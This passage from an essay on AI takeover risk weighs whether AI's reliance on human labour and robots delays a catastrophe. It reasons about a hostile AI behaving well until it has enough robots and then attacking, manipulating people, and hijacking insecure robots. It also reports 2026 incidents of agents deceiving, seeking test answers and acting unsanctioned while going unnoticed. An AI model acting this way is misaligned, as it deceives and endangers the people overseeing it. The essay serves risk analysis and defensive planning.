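AI would need fewer robots if it only had to survive for a while instead of growing indefinitely. A much smaller population of AI systems might run for years on existing chips and solar panels, especially with nobody else using electricity, and spend that time building more robots. Cotra mentions that if people died before the robots were ready, AI systems might find a creative solution. No one has worked out the minimum number of robots they would need to recover from that position.

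### Whether this dependence is reassuring

The argument that human extinction is at least a decade away because AI can't survive without tens of millions of people depends on several premises.

Needing people for physical work might not stop an AI system from turning against them, because a hostile system could behave well until it had enough robots and then attack. Waiting would be risky for the system, since people might discover its intentions, change its goals or replace it with a newer model. If they had a 20% chance of doing so each year (an invented figure), the system would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. This risk is somewhat reassuring, but it also gives the system a reason to act early, perhaps by seizing control while keeping people at work.

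The argument also assumes that an AI system would avoid an attack it couldn't survive. The 2026 incidents are a reason not to rely on this. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and AISI says its agents' deception was a by-product of trying to complete a task. Neither group needed to plan for its own survival in order to do harm. A person who used AI to kill on a large scale might also not care what happened to the AI afterwards.

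One reply is that killing everyone would be much harder than breaking into a company, and a system capable of planning it would probably foresee that its power supply would fail once people were gone. It could not pursue most goals without electricity. This makes a suicidal attack less likely, but that protection depends on the system's foresight and goals. The state of robotics limits AI's ability to outlive humanity, but not necessarily its ability to destroy it.

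Another premise is that people won't give AI systems enough robots to become independent. Kokotajlo expects companies and governments to give them that many. He imagines a company with superintelligent AI buying car factories and converting them to make robots for mining, construction and factory work. At first it would pay millions of people to build things, with AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. He thinks the United States and China would each be afraid to hold back in case the other didn't. Davidson and Hadshar add that cheap robot labour could reduce hunger and disease, which would be a good reason to build the robots.

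The reply is that governments would have time to impose conditions. Nobody can convert the world's car factories overnight or without others noticing, and a government could limit how many robots any one AI system controls. But rival countries in a race would struggle to keep conditions that slow production. AI systems could also secretly obtain part of what they needed by manipulating people, as one does in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo's group published.

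AI systems might also take control of robots that people never meant to give them. Researchers have found serious security flaws in commercial robots, especially Unitree's. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported a backdoor in one of Unitree's older products, and the company said its newer robots, including its humanoids, were unaffected. But by September 2025, researchers had published a different flaw that gave attackers complete control of two of Unitree's robot dog models and two of its humanoid models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, one infected robot could take over others nearby without human help.

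*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that Unitree's G1 humanoid has some sophisticated protections, including two layers of encryption, but also critical weaknesses. An attacker could use the robot to collect data secretly or to launch attacks on other systems.

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described another way to gain full control of a G1 from nearby without a password. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) says it is still unverified which software versions fix the problem. The attack can also spread between robots, but Laflamme tested that on only two machines in one room (Security Affairs, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*), so nobody knows how far it would spread in practice.

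Companies other than Unitree are also affected. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in household robot vacuums and a military-style robot dog. The makers have fixed some of these flaws. The article also reports on a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which could be exploited without touching the machine.

Hijacking robots would not make them more skilled. An AI system that took over every humanoid shipped in 2025 and 2026 would have fewer than 100,000 machines, and people would still have to repair them. It could use them to spy, damage equipment or hurt someone, but not to run a power station. The danger will increase as robots improve. If millions of them could do skilled work and shared the same security flaw, an AI system might suddenly gain a large part of the workforce it needed.

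The last premise is that only robots can replace human labour. The tiny self-replicating machines Cotra describes, which might copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, could make robots unnecessary. She says it is hard to justify a very low probability for this. Developing them would start in a laboratory, so an AI system would at first still need skilled people or existing laboratory equipment. But if it succeeded, the number of robots would no longer be a useful guide to when AI could manage without people.

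### What the lag buys

Even if all of these objections are right, the lag makes attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. For now, any AI plan that requires substantial physical work needs people, who may become suspicious, refuse or report what they see. In AISI's incident, a person rejected the harmful code during an ordinary review. AISI says several attempts came close to succeeding, so human judgment is an unreliable barrier, but replacing those people with obedient robots would remove it.

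People can also repair the damage from a cyberattack while AI has no physical means of stopping them. Engineers can replace computers, disconnect networks and operate some equipment by hand. An AI system that lost its data centre couldn't rebuild it without human help. People's advantage will shrink as robots take over maintenance, even if AI is still far from self-sufficient.

The lag should also give some warning. Robot factories, mines and power stations are much harder to hide than a change in a model's behaviour, and governments could track how many people AI still needs. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to make themselves less dependent on people, because a system attempting a takeover would probably do this. She also says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

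Robot makers could use the lag to fix their robots' security while hijacked robots can still do little. For example, they could give each robot a physical off switch that no software can override, or prevent a hijacked robot from sending commands to others.

People can still cut the power to a data centre, but first they have to discover that something is wrong. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then its agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for about three days. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for two months.
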